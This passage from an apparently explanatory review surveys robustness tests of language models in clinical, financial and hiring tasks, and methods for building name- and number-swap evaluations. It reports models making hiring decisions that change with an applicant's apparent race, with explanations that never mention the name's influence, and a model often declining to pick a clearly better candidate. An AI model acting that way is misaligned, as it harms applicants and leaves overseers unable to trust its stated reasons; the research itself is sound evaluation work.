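| A kidney reading changes but stays on the same side of a treatment threshold | None under that rule |
| A kidney reading crosses the threshold | The recommendation changes |
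| Body weight doubles, for a drug given per kilogram | The dose doubles, up to any maximum |
| Heart rate rises from 89 to 120 in intensive care | Estimated risk should rise, by an uncertain amount |

In *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026) tested changes in format that should not affect a model's answers. They presented vital signs from hospital records as structured data, as sentences with fixed wording, and in the varied styles of real clinical notes. A program computed the correct answers. The researchers report 1,624 questions, but the categories they list add up to 1,424.

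The next table shows accuracy for four of the 17 models, first with structured data and then with realistic notes.

| Model | Finding a value (%) | Calculating (%) | Finding when a reading met a condition (%) | Counting readings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 → 98.8 | 97.3 → 93.5 | 86.7 → 72.2 | 78.6 → 62.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 → 96.3 | 96.7 → 92.5 | 95.3 → 83.0 | 82.6 → 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 → 96.3 | 96.0 → 92.2 | 93.7 → 79.4 | 73.6 → 61.7 |
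| UltraMedical 8B | 89.6 → 66.3 | 66.7 → 42.7 | 27.2 → 18.9 | 31.3 → 15.4 |

The stronger models could find and use individual values in either format but had trouble when a question required checking every reading. Fixed sentences barely affected GPT-5, so ordinary language alone was not the problem. In a separate test, abbreviations and missing units caused most of the additional counting errors, while punctuation changes made little difference.

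Faulty notes may account for some of the losses. The researchers checked 100 samples of the realistic notes and found 96 correct. If 4% of individual records are faulty, a patient with ten records has about a one-in-three chance of at least one fault (1 − 0.96¹⁰). Not every fault would change the count, but faults at this rate would still affect counting much more than finding a single value, which matches the results. GPT-5 also scored surprisingly low on structured data in the third task, below GPT-4.1 mini. The answer had to match a date and time exactly, so formatting may explain part of the low score.

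The programs that compute a test's correct answers can also contain mistakes. MedCalc-Bench asks models to work out clinical scores from patient notes, and *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) reports more than 20 errors in its calculators. Giving two GLM models the relevant formula raised their accuracy from about 52% to between 81% and 85%, and GPT-5.2 reached 95% to 97%. Many failures on the original test therefore came from not remembering a formula, which a clinician would normally look up, so they are weak evidence of whether a model can interpret a patient's numbers.

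### Patient details that should change the answer

Drug-safety rules often apply only to some patients. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, wrote 284 questions about fixed cases and 183 in which they changed a detail such as age, pregnancy or kidney function so that a rule started or stopped applying. Experts checked every question. The changed cases include 89 pairs with the same answer options. The last column of the table shows how often a model answered both questions in a pair correctly.

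| Model | Fixed cases (%) | Changed cases (%) | Rule applies (%) | Rule no longer applies (%) | Both in a pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.6 | 77.9 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5 | 63.4 | 70.4 | 61.8 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.3 | 56.8 | 67.6 | 50.0 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.2 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 42.6 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6 | 48.1 | 62.0 | 35.3 | 21.3 |
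| MedGemma 27B | 67.6 | 51.4 | 76.1 | 32.4 | 23.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7 | 33.3 | 53.5 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Average of 28 models | 63.6 | 45.1 | 57.7 | 37.1 | 20.0 |

All 28 models did worse on the changed cases. This difference is not a variant gap, because the two sets contain different questions and the changed cases may be harder. The low score on pairs adds little evidence, since a model that answered each question in a pair independently with 45.1% accuracy would get both right about 20% of the time.

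Models sometimes keep a warning after a changed detail makes it unnecessary. In one question, a 73-year-old man has a creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, of 52 mL per minute. The rule calls for a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol only below 30, so the right answer is that none of the listed drugs needs a reduction. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, noted the reading and reached this answer, then switched to tramadol. When models made this kind of error, they mentioned the changed detail 85.6% of the time, so they had usually read it.

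The multiple-choice format may exaggerate this weakness, because the right answer after a rule stops applying is often "None of the above". Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, removed the right option from medical questions that models had answered correctly. All eight models, including OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, often chose a wrong option even when "None of the above" was available. A model that avoids that option would seem to be failing to withdraw a warning. Hou and colleagues could check for this by having models judge each drug separately.

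Accuracy also depended on which detail changed, averaging 84.5% for pregnancy, 51.5% for kidney and dose thresholds, 46.8% for age thresholds and 30.0% for rules triggered by another medical condition. The researchers suggest that models do best when one obvious fact points to a well-known warning.

Predictions about a patient's future are harder to score because they have no exact answer. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) changed one vital sign at a time in 1,001 intensive-care notes and checked whether eight models' predictions moved in the expected direction. With full notes, the predictions moved as expected 67.1% of the time for risk of death and 65.2% for length of stay. With short notes containing only vital signs and basic personal details, the figures were 87.9% and 81.0%. A weaker response to a full note may not be a mistake, because the rest of the text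 still describes the patient's original condition.

Accuracy can hide such differences. On the short notes, GPT-OSS 120B predicted survival or death correctly for 93% of patients, the highest score of the eight models. But only 7% of the patients died, so predicting that everyone would survive would have been just as accurate.

### What examination questions can show

A correct answer to a new exam question is evidence that a model has relevant knowledge and can use it to choose between options, but it is much weaker evidence about how the model would perform in clinical use. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a final answer doesn't show whether the model relied on the right evidence, or whether an irrelevant detail would have changed its recommendation.

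Wen and colleagues altered exam questions in other ways to test some of the assumptions behind the scores. Most large models gave consistent answers when the order of the options changed, but small ones often did not, which suggests that the small models had memorised some answers. When the researchers removed the right option and told the models in the prompt that they could answer "None of the above", without listing it as an option, most models were right less than 40% of the time. This failure matters more in practice than in an exam because a doctor asking for advice may not know whether any of the treatments under consideration is suitable.

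Altered questions still describe tidier cases than real patient records do. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* uses kidney-disease cases written around treatment thresholds. The paper notes that real records have missing or conflicting laboratory values and that its own cases gave no history of earlier treatment. It concludes that its results support the testing method, not the use of any model with patients.

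Exams also don't test how well a model works when a member of the public is asking the questions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* gave members of the public medical scenarios and had them use a model to decide what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. It also tested the models alone, on the same scenarios and on 236 related MedQA questions. This design can separate a model's lack of knowledge from problems in the conversation, such as a user leaving out an important symptom. A similar trial could test name swaps by giving some participants a drug's brand name and others its generic name.

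## Finance, hiring and the risk of error in use

A company's name, like a drug's, can give a model useful information. It can also lead the model to use knowledge of events that happened after the news it is given, which makes tests on old news misleading. An applicant's name has no bearing on who should get a job, so any effect it has on a hiring decision is a fault.

### What a company's name gives away

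Investors usually check a trading strategy by running it on past news, a procedure called a backtest. If the strategy uses a language model trained on text published after that news, the model's output may reflect what happened next. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) illustrate this with a neutral headline saying that Google will announce its 2019 third-quarter earnings tomorrow. A model that has learned about the poor results might rate the headline as bad, which is look-ahead bias. A model that has learned only that Google did well in 2019 might rate it as good, which Glasserman and Lin call the distraction effect.

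They tested GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, on 129,431 headlines collected from the web and 181,908 from Thomson Reuters. The Thomson Reuters headlines were about large companies in the S&P 500 index. The model judged whether each headline was good or bad for the company's shares. A simulated strategy bought the shares after good news, bet against them after bad news, and held each position for about a day. The researchers then replaced the company's name and main products with "Blahblahblah" and ran the test again. The table shows average daily returns in basis points (hundredths of a percent), before trading costs.

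| Headlines | Period | Names shown | Names hidden | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Up to September 2021 | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters | Up to September 2021 | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Web | After September 2021 | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | After September 2021 | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

Over the period covered by the model's training data, the strategy earned more with company names hidden, even though remembering what happened to a share should raise returns. Glasserman and Lin conclude that the model's general knowledge about the companies hurt returns more than its recall helped. In one example, GPT-3.5 rated Pfizer's plan to buy Allergan for $160 billion as bad news for Allergan, but as good news when Allergan's name was hidden. Allergan's shares rose 6% after the news. The model may have remembered that the deal collapsed six months later.

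The breakdown of individual judgements gives less support to this conclusion. For the Thomson Reuters headlines in the training period, hiding the names lowered the share of wrong calls from 16.2% to 12.9%, but it also lowered the share of right calls from 17.1% to 12.8%. The model mostly made fewer calls. When it made one, it was right about half the time with or without the names, so it is not clear that hiding them helped it read the headlines better. The method also hid only one company per headline, so Pfizer's name would have stayed in the Allergan example, and a deal of that size is easy to recognise.

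### Removing the other clues

Engelberg and colleagues proposed a more thorough method, entity neutering, in 2025. A language model masks identifying details and paraphrases the text, repeating this until another model can no longer identify the company. They found that the neutered text had similar sentiment to the original and predicted returns about as well.

But a model can still identify a company from neutered text. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, gave GPT-4o a neutered transcript of an earnings call, in which managers discuss results with investors. The names, numbers, places and dates were masked, but the text still mentioned design centres, a retail division and a change in tax law. GPT-4o correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, the quarter and the year. In a wider test on anonymised calls, it recognised Apple, Meta and Microsoft every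 time, and each of the other four largest US technology companies more than 85% of the time. These companies are among the most widely discussed in the world, so the rates for ordinary firms are probably lower.

Telling the model to ignore what it knows did not work either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 when predicting whether quarterly US economic growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later quarters within its training data. For quarters after its training data ended in October 2023, it was right only 40% of the time, though there can have been only a few of these. The researchers argue that when a model has already seen an outcome, a correct forecast is equally consistent with skill and memory, so only forecasts of events after its training data ends can show skill.

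In a 2024 study by Levy, altering financial statements reduced the accuracy of models' predictions to chance. Memorisation would produce this result, but a skilled analyst would also have done worse if the altered figures no longer matched the company's later performance.

A model that recognises a company may not use what it remembers about it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests this by estimating how well a model recalls each outcome and checking whether its forecasts are better where recall is stronger. When recall was one standard deviation higher, the link between the model's reading of a headline and the next day's return was about 32% stronger. According to a conference *Discussion* of the paper, this effect was no longer significant after the training cutoff, although the model's readings could still predict returns.

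Hiding names and numbers also removes useful information. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini estimate from call transcripts whether a company's credit rating would fall within a year. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so that data could not have included the outcomes. The model still predicted downgrades better from the original transcripts than from two anonymised versions, one of them neutered. Masking the name and number hides the difference between a plan to lay off 10,000 people at a struggling retailer, which may mean trouble, and the same plan at a profitable technology company, which may mean careful cost control.

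About 40% of the loss arose because the model missed a reason for concern or cited a different passage, and the rest because it interpreted the same passage differently. A model that does worse on anonymised text is therefore not necessarily relying on memory.

The researchers also found little sign of look-ahead bias in calls from the last year before the cutoff. That test was weak because many of the outcomes came after the cutoff, so the model could not have recalled them.

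For investors, the main risk is a strategy that performs better in a backtest than in use. When a model reads today's news, its training data can't include what happens next, and hiding the company's name would discard useful information.

### Name swaps on résumés

Economists have long tested employers by sending them applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did the same with 14 models and 24,024 pairs of profiles for entry-level jobs. One profile in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model saw one profile at a time and answered yes or no to offering the applicant a phone interview.

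GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White names than for Black names. The gap in a large field experiment with US employers was 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

A model can have a small average gap between groups and still change many decisions when the name changes. GPT-3.5 favoured the White name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443, so its decision differed in 5.8% of pairs. Llama 3.1 8B's decision differed in 15% of pairs, although its average gap was only 3 points. The most consistent of the later models gave different answers in 2.3% of pairs, so GPT-5.4-mini's decisions must have differed at least that often, with the changes roughly cancelling out between the groups. That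 balance does not help the individual applicants who lose an interview because of their name.

The job postings in this test contained only basic details, and adding context can change the result. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, put different names on real IT résumés and told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, interview rates for Black and White applicants differed by less than 2 points in the four open models. Adding a description of Meta from its careers page raised the gap to 11 points for Mistral Small 24B, and to 6–9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these gaps favoured Black applicants. When the three commercial models reasoned before answering, the gap disappeared, but came back when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

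Results also vary with the task. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions, whereas most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' test favoured women for interviews. Names were only part of the cause, because the male and female versions also differed in title, pronouns and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

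Some tests find no significant effect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes Vohra and Ravikiran's preregistered study of hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons between names was significant after correction for multiple tests. Asking the models to rank applicants instead of rating them made about as much difference as the applicants' group did. A result from one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will treat names in another company's software.

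### Unequal treatment and poor judgement

A model can treat every group alike and still choose the wrong people. For example, a model that rejected everyone would pass any name-swap test. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, therefore tested separately for poor choices and unequal treatment. In some pairs of résumés, one candidate had up to three more relevant qualifications, and the model should have chosen that candidate. In others, the candidates were equally qualified but appeared to differ in race or gender, and the model should have declined to choose. The table shows how often five models responded correctly for software engineering jobs.

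| Model | Chose the better candidate (%) | Declined to choose between equals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97 | 95 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96 | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 94 | 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80 | 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72 | 96 |

Gemma 3 12B nearly always picked the better candidate when there was one, but it usually also picked one when neither was better. Llama 3.3 70B usually recognized when neither was better, but it often failed to pick the better candidate when there was one, mostly because it declined to choose.

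The test for bias is whether the models select one group more often. Preferring one of two equally qualified candidates does not prove bias, because their résumés also differed in wording. When the models had to choose, they selected White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

The two faults need different remedies. A tester can detect unequal treatment without knowing who deserves the job, simply by swapping names. The obvious remedy is to remove the names, but Karvonen and Marks found that models also inferred race from the colleges that applicants were affiliated with. They had more success with editing the model's internal activity:

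edited activity = original activity − (position − midpoint) × direction

The edit first finds the direction that separates two groups, such as Black and White applicants, by taking the difference between the model's average activity for each. It then moves the activity for every applicant along that direction to the midpoint between the groups, so the model can no longer easily tell them apart. This reduced all the gaps to below 2.5 points.

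This does not help a model recognise a better candidate. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Testers need cases with a known right answer to measure poor judgement. The remedies for it are a more capable model or human review of doubtful cases.

### From a test score to errors in use

A gap in accuracy between variants can be expressed as a number of extra errors. In the experiment with documents about invented countries and companies, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.67% to 92.30%. At those rates, the model would make 337 more errors in 10,000 cases (770 instead of 433).

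The increase would be that large only if every document in use were as unfamiliar as an invented one. More generally:

extra errors that cause harm = number of cases × share with unfamiliar names × gap in accuracy × share of errors that nobody catches

If a fifth of the 10,000 cases involve unfamiliar names, the model makes about 67 extra errors. If reviewers catch three quarters of them, about 17 remain. The model would make 433 errors even if every name were familiar, so for most users its ordinary error rate matters more than the gap between familiar and unfamiliar names.

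Overall accuracy can conceal who bears the errors. In this example it would still be 95.0%, almost unchanged, but the error rate would be 7.7% for the fifth of names that are unfamiliar and 4.3% for the rest. If the unfamiliar names belong mostly to small firms, or to applicants from one country, those groups face nearly twice the risk of error. If many employers use the same model, the same applicant could also lose out repeatedly.

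Models may not always perform worse on unfamiliar names. In Glasserman and Lin's test, GPT-3.5 was more willing to give an opinion on large companies. The companies it recommended buying in the training period had an average market value of $35 billion, compared with $18 billion for those on which it made no recommendation. If general knowledge does distract a model, its performance will suffer most on well-known companies.

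Some errors are easier to notice than others. An analyst can check a misquoted profit against the company's accounts, but a recruiter sees each applicant under only one name, so a decision that depended on the name looks like any other. The model's explanation may not reveal the name's influence. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and neither appeared in its reasoning.

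### Why the risk may be smaller

Real systems have safeguards that most of these tests leave out. A calculator, for example, prevents most arithmetic errors, though not set-up errors.

Retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, should help when a model lacks facts about an obscure company. It would probably do less to reduce the gap on invented documents, because those already contained the facts the model needed.

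Human checks help only if people are willing to disagree with the model. *BiasLab* (2026) describes a study in which people chose equally between racial groups when they worked alone, but followed a racially biased AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time. Reviewers might do better if they made their own judgement before seeing the model's recommendation.

Newer models have smaller gaps in several of the tests, including those on school arithmetic and hiring. The tests may also exaggerate the problem, because a real but little-known firm often has a name made of ordinary words, and its documents usually mention some familiar people or places. But greater realism sometimes makes results worse. Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps after adding company details, and when Castleman and colleagues used real anonymised résumés from Reddit, the models chose the better candidate about 9 points less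 often. The gaps measured in tests could therefore be larger or smaller than those in a given use.

There is little public evidence from deployed systems to settle this, and the studies of finance and hiring described here all used simulated decisions. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not establish that the claims are true. Employers may not know their own error rates either, because they seldom find out how well the people they rejected would have done.

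### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for uses it classes as high-risk, including recruitment. *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Their instructions for use must state how accurate they are and by which measures. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

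Article 15 sets no minimum score and does not mention tests that swap names or numbers. A provider could use such tests as evidence of robustness, but the article sets no limit on the acceptable gap in results. It also has no general rule on equal treatment, so a system could meet a target for overall accuracy and still favour one group. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, addresses that problem more directly by requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools.

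These European duties do not apply yet. Under an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, in July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. According to *EU AI Omnibus*, these uses include recruitment and employee evaluation, and the duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028.

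Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using an older, unchanged hiring system that has never met the requirements of Article 15.

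## How to build a robust evaluation

Testers can use name and number swaps to support a claim of robustness under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act only if they rule out other causes of a lower score, such as harder arithmetic, faulty variants or a scoring rule that penalizes ordinary mistakes.

### Where invariance tests come from

The practice of testing language systems with changes that should not affect the output goes back to CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*. They adapted it from metamorphic testing, which software engineers use when they don't know the correct output in advance. The engineers change an input and check whether the output responds as it should. In CheckList, an invariance test makes a change that should leave the output the same, and a directional expectation test makes one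 that should move it in a known direction.

One invariance test swapped people's names in tweets to airlines. The name should not affect whether a tweet is classified as positive or negative, but failure rates across the five systems tested ranged from 2.4% to 15.1%. When place names were swapped, the rates ranged from 6.4% to 20.8%.

A system that ignored names completely would pass all of these tests, so testers also need swaps that should change the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether systems could tell if two questions were duplicates. When they changed the same name in both questions, which should not affect the answer, two research models failed 11.8% and 9.4% of the time. When they changed the name in only one question, so that the two were no longer duplicates, the failure rates were 35.1% and 30.1%.

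### Choosing the originals and writing the templates

Testers should draw the original questions at random from a benchmark and record any they leave out. They should not pick questions because a model has already solved them, since this can create a drop in score on the variants even if the model is not sensitive to names or numbers. For example, a model with an 80% chance of solving any version of any question would score 100% on originals chosen this way and 80% on their variants.

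The next step is to turn each question into a template. *VAR-MATH* describes a useful sequence for this: find how the answer depends on the quantities in the question, replace those quantities with variables, write the answer as a formula, and set rules for rounding. Some numbers have to stay fixed, such as π or the 60 minutes in an hour. Others depend on another variable, as when one child has twice as many marbles as another.

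Number ranges should keep the arithmetic about as hard as in the original. For the toy-counting problem (31 + 8 + 9 + 14 = 62), suitable ranges would be 20 to 49 for the blocks, 5 to 9 for the animals and for the rings, and 10 to 30 for the balls, and the total would be calculated from the chosen values. The total then always has two digits, the original is one of the variants, and there are 30 × 5 × 5 × 21 = 15,750 combinations.

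Ranges like these can still make a calculation harder by requiring more carrying or a less convenient division. Testers should compare the numbers in originals and variants at every step of the solution, not only in the text. Checking that each template can produce its own original also helps, and would have exposed the problem with the published toy template.

### Choosing the names

A single list of common first names can show whether a model depends on the exact wording of a question. Testing whether unfamiliar names cause errors requires separate lists of common, rare and invented names. Testers who care about fairness also need names from different countries and communities, such as the local names Xu and colleagues used in each language.

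A name that is common in Nigeria may be rare in a model's training data and take several tokens, so a drop in accuracy could come from the name's origin, its rarity, or its token count. Testers can separate these causes by including rare English names and matching the name lists by token count. They can also count how often each name occurs in open training datasets, though these counts are only a rough guide to a commercial model's training data.

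Each template should appear with names from every list, with the numbers unchanged. Names that are also ordinary words, such as Will or Mark, can make a sentence ambiguous and are best left out.

### Checking answers, questions and scoring

A program should compute the answer to every variant, using exact fractions where rounding could matter. It should reproduce the published answer from the original values. But a wrong formula can give the right result for one set of values by chance, so a second person should write a solution independently and compare the two on many variants.

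People then need to read the questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues read ten random variants of each template. Someone who reads ten random variants will miss a fault about 11% of the time if it affects a fifth of the template's variants (0.8¹⁰), and about 60% of the time if it affects one in twenty. Testers can catch more faults by also reading the variants with the smallest and largest allowed values. Templates drafted by a language model need a full review, since almost half of the questions and answers in the study of invented countries needed correction.

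Comparing models' results can reveal faulty questions that reviewers overlook. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) flag a variant when most models fail it but solve the original. In MathCheck, a published mathematics benchmark, they found 4 faulty rewordings in 129 groups of questions this way. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second to last among four models, because it had given the answers in the faulty key while other models had mostly been marked wrong.

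This method cannot detect a faulty question whose listed answer happens to be right. With number swaps, it will also flag variants that are sound but hard, and deleting those would hide a real weakness in the model. A person should therefore check each flagged item before it is removed.

Ideally, people should also solve a sample of originals and variants under the same conditions. If they do worse on the variants too, the questions have probably become harder.

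Finally, testers need to check the program that extracts and marks the models' answers, since a parser that rejects ordinary scientific notation can produce a large false drop in accuracy. They can run the program on correct answers written in many formats and read a sample of the responses it marked wrong. They should check originals and variants separately, because changing a problem's numbers can produce large or fractional answers, which can be written in more ways.

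### Keeping part of the test private

Generating new variants for each round of testing makes memorised answers useless, but developers can still train on the templates. Templates that have never been public give better protection. For this reason, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, has started a voluntary programme that tests models on hidden data in a closed environment.

Keeping the test questions private makes it harder for others to find mistakes in them. A reasonable compromise is to publish some templates and keep the rest private. The tester can also publish a hash of the private set, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data, so that others can later confirm that the questions stayed the same. Every question sent to a commercial model reaches its developer's servers, so testers should replace the private set from time to time or obtain an agreement that the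 developer will not train on it.

### Conditions that separate the explanations

A test that changes names and numbers together cannot show which change caused a drop. The following conditions allow more specific comparisons.

| Condition | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Original with only a trivial change, such as extra spacing | How often answers change for reasons unrelated to names or numbers |
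| Common names only | Dependence on the exact wording |
| Rare or invented names only | The familiarity effect |
| New numbers within the original range | Recall of old answers |
| New numbers outside the original range | The effect of harder arithmetic and unusual values |
| New names and new numbers | Whether the separate effects add up |
| Newly written questions of equal difficulty | Memorisation of the benchmark, including its solution methods |

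The evaluation should test models on the changed-number problems both with and without a calculator, to separate arithmetic errors from errors in setting up the problem. If the new numbers are in the same range as the original ones, a drop in accuracy that remains with a calculator suggests memorisation more strongly, especially if the model often repeats the answer to the original problem. The model must also answer the original problems with the calculator, since the tool and its instructions can change those scores too.

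Reusing values across conditions is important. In GSM-Symbolic, changing names and numbers together lowered scores by more than their separate effects would predict, but differences between the sets of numbers may have caused this. Testing every set of numbers once with the old names and once with the new ones would show whether the names made the difference.

Newly written questions take more work than any other condition because people have to write them and match their difficulty. But they can show when a model has only learned the templates' solution methods, which number swaps cannot do.

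### Gaps, error ratios and all-variants accuracy

The variant gap is A₀ − Aᵥ, where A₀ is accuracy on the originals and Aᵥ is accuracy on the variants. An alternative is to compare the two error rates:

error ratio = (1 − Aᵥ) / (1 − A₀)

The accuracy gap and the error ratio can rank models differently. In Xu and colleagues' English results, new numbers lowered Gemma 2 27B's accuracy from 90.3% to 56.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 96.8% to 83.1%. Gemma had the larger gap, 34.3 points against 13.7, but Gemini had the larger ratio, because its error rate rose from 3.2% to 16.9%, a factor of 5.3 compared with 4.5 for Gemma. The gap is more useful for estimating how many extra mistakes a user will see. The ratio shows how misleading the original error rate was, but it is unstable for very accurate models. Gemini made only about eight mistakes on the originals, so a few more or fewer would change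 its ratio considerably.

All-variants accuracy, the share of templates for which a model answers every variant correctly, helps distinguish occasional errors on all kinds of problem from consistent failure on a few, which average accuracy cannot do. Suppose each template has five variants and a model answers 98% of all variants correctly. If the errors are independent and spread evenly over the templates, its all-variants accuracy will be about 0.98⁵ = 90.4%. If the model instead fails every variant of the same 2% of templates, its all-variants accuracy will be 98%.

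Real results usually lie between these extremes. Light-R1-7B-DS, one of the models tested with *VAR-MATH*, solved 78.6% of the original AMC questions and 75.8% of the variants, but its all-variants accuracy was only 54.9%. Most of the apparent drop from 78.6% to 54.9% came from the scoring rule. With five variants per template, independent errors would have given about 25% (0.758⁵), so the model's errors were concentrated in particular templates.

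An all-variants score means little without the number of variants, and estimating the score for many variants from a few is risky. If a model answers five out of five variants of a template correctly, a direct estimate gives it a 100% chance of answering fifty out of fifty correctly. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) examines the same problem for repeated attempts at one task. With ten attempts per task, a direct estimate of the chance of succeeding 60 times in a row was wrong by 11.95 percentage points on average. First estimating how success rates vary across all the tasks reduced the error to 4.89 points.

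### Counting only questions the model can solve

Another approach is to take the questions a model solves in their original form and count how many it fails in at least one variant. Thomas and Thomas did this with theorems that a model had to judge true or false. Of 43 theorems that all nine models judged correctly in the original wording, rewording changed DeepSeek V3's answer on 4.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5's answer on 41.9%.

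This removes only part of the distortion caused by differences in accuracy, though they argue that it removes all of it. A model that passed the original and has an independent 95% chance of judging each of six rewordings correctly would still fail at least one about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶).

Repeated answers give much better evidence of sensitivity than a single failure does. To find out how many failures were due to chance, the researchers asked each question eight times and counted a failure only if the model answered correctly at most twice. Claude Haiku 4.5 still failed on 35.4% of the theorems it knew, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10.6%. Most of Haiku's failures were therefore reproducible.

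### Answers that change in both directions

A rewording can also help a model solve a question that it originally failed. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, measured changes in both directions for eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They used 500 problems from each of three benchmarks and had a language model reword them, for example by changing the tone, the order or the entities mentioned. From the results they calculated two limits:

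best case = original accuracy + share of all problems that only a rewording got right

worst case = original accuracy − share of all problems that the model solved in the original wording but failed in some rewording

The best-case score counts a problem as solved if the model succeeds on any version, and the worst-case score only if it succeeds on every version. Across all models and benchmarks, the two scores differed by an average of 74.7 points.

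| Model and test | Worst case (%) | Original (%) | Best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, GSM8K | 38.0 | 94.8 | 99.0 |
| Phi-4, GSM8K | 38.2 | 93.4 | 99.2 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 2.8 | 48.4 | 91.2 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-Hard | 0.0 | 9.0 | 46.6 |

These ranges are wide partly because each problem had many versions. The paper gives the average number of rewordings as 20.2 in one place and roughly 13 in another. With 13 rewordings and the original, a model with an independent 93.4% chance of solving each version would solve all 14 about 38% of the time. That is almost exactly Phi-4's worst case, so ordinary error rates could produce a range this wide. Real errors tend to cluster in hard problems, but a low worst case alone is not a sign of unusual fragility.

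A model that starts at 95% accuracy has many correct answers to lose and few wrong ones to fix. This mostly explains why strong models lost far more answers than they gained in the tests by Thakur and colleagues. They also conclude from this result that the best models' scores depend most on wording. But as a share of the answers each model originally had right, GPT-OSS-20B lost 60% on GSM8K and Mistral-7B lost 94%, so the stronger model was more robust by that measure.

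The type of rewording mattered a good deal. Turning a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% of correct answers wrong, while adding spacing did so for 11.7%. Replacing entities did less damage than adding a persona, such as an artist, but entity replacement included more than name swaps. In one example, "the second book" became "the next book".

Faulty rewordings may explain some of the losses. In the paper's main example, the third of four books is 5 mm thinner than the second. The part of the rewording that the paper prints asks for this difference instead of stating it. If the rest did not give the figure, Phi-4 was right to reply that it had too little information. Language models checked the rewordings and marked the answers without human review. Using other models in these roles reduced the average loss from 45.9 to as little as 34.0 points, but hardly changed which models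 looked most fragile.

### Why 5,000 questions can count as 100

A model that fails one variant of a template is more likely to fail the others, so variants of the same template are not independent evidence. Suppose a model answers 50 variants of each of 100 templates and gets 90% right. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance of a single score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Suppose 0.06 of this comes from differences between templates and 0.03 from differences between variants of the same template.

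The first part averages out over only 100 templates, while the second averages out over all 5,000 answers:

standard error = √(0.06/100 + 0.03/5,000) = √0.000606 = 0.025, or 2.5 points

Treating all 5,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of √(0.09/5,000), or 0.4 points, making the result look about six times as precise as it is. Using ten times as many variants per template would still leave the standard error at 2.5 points, but spreading the same 5,000 questions over 1,000 templates would reduce it to 0.8 points.

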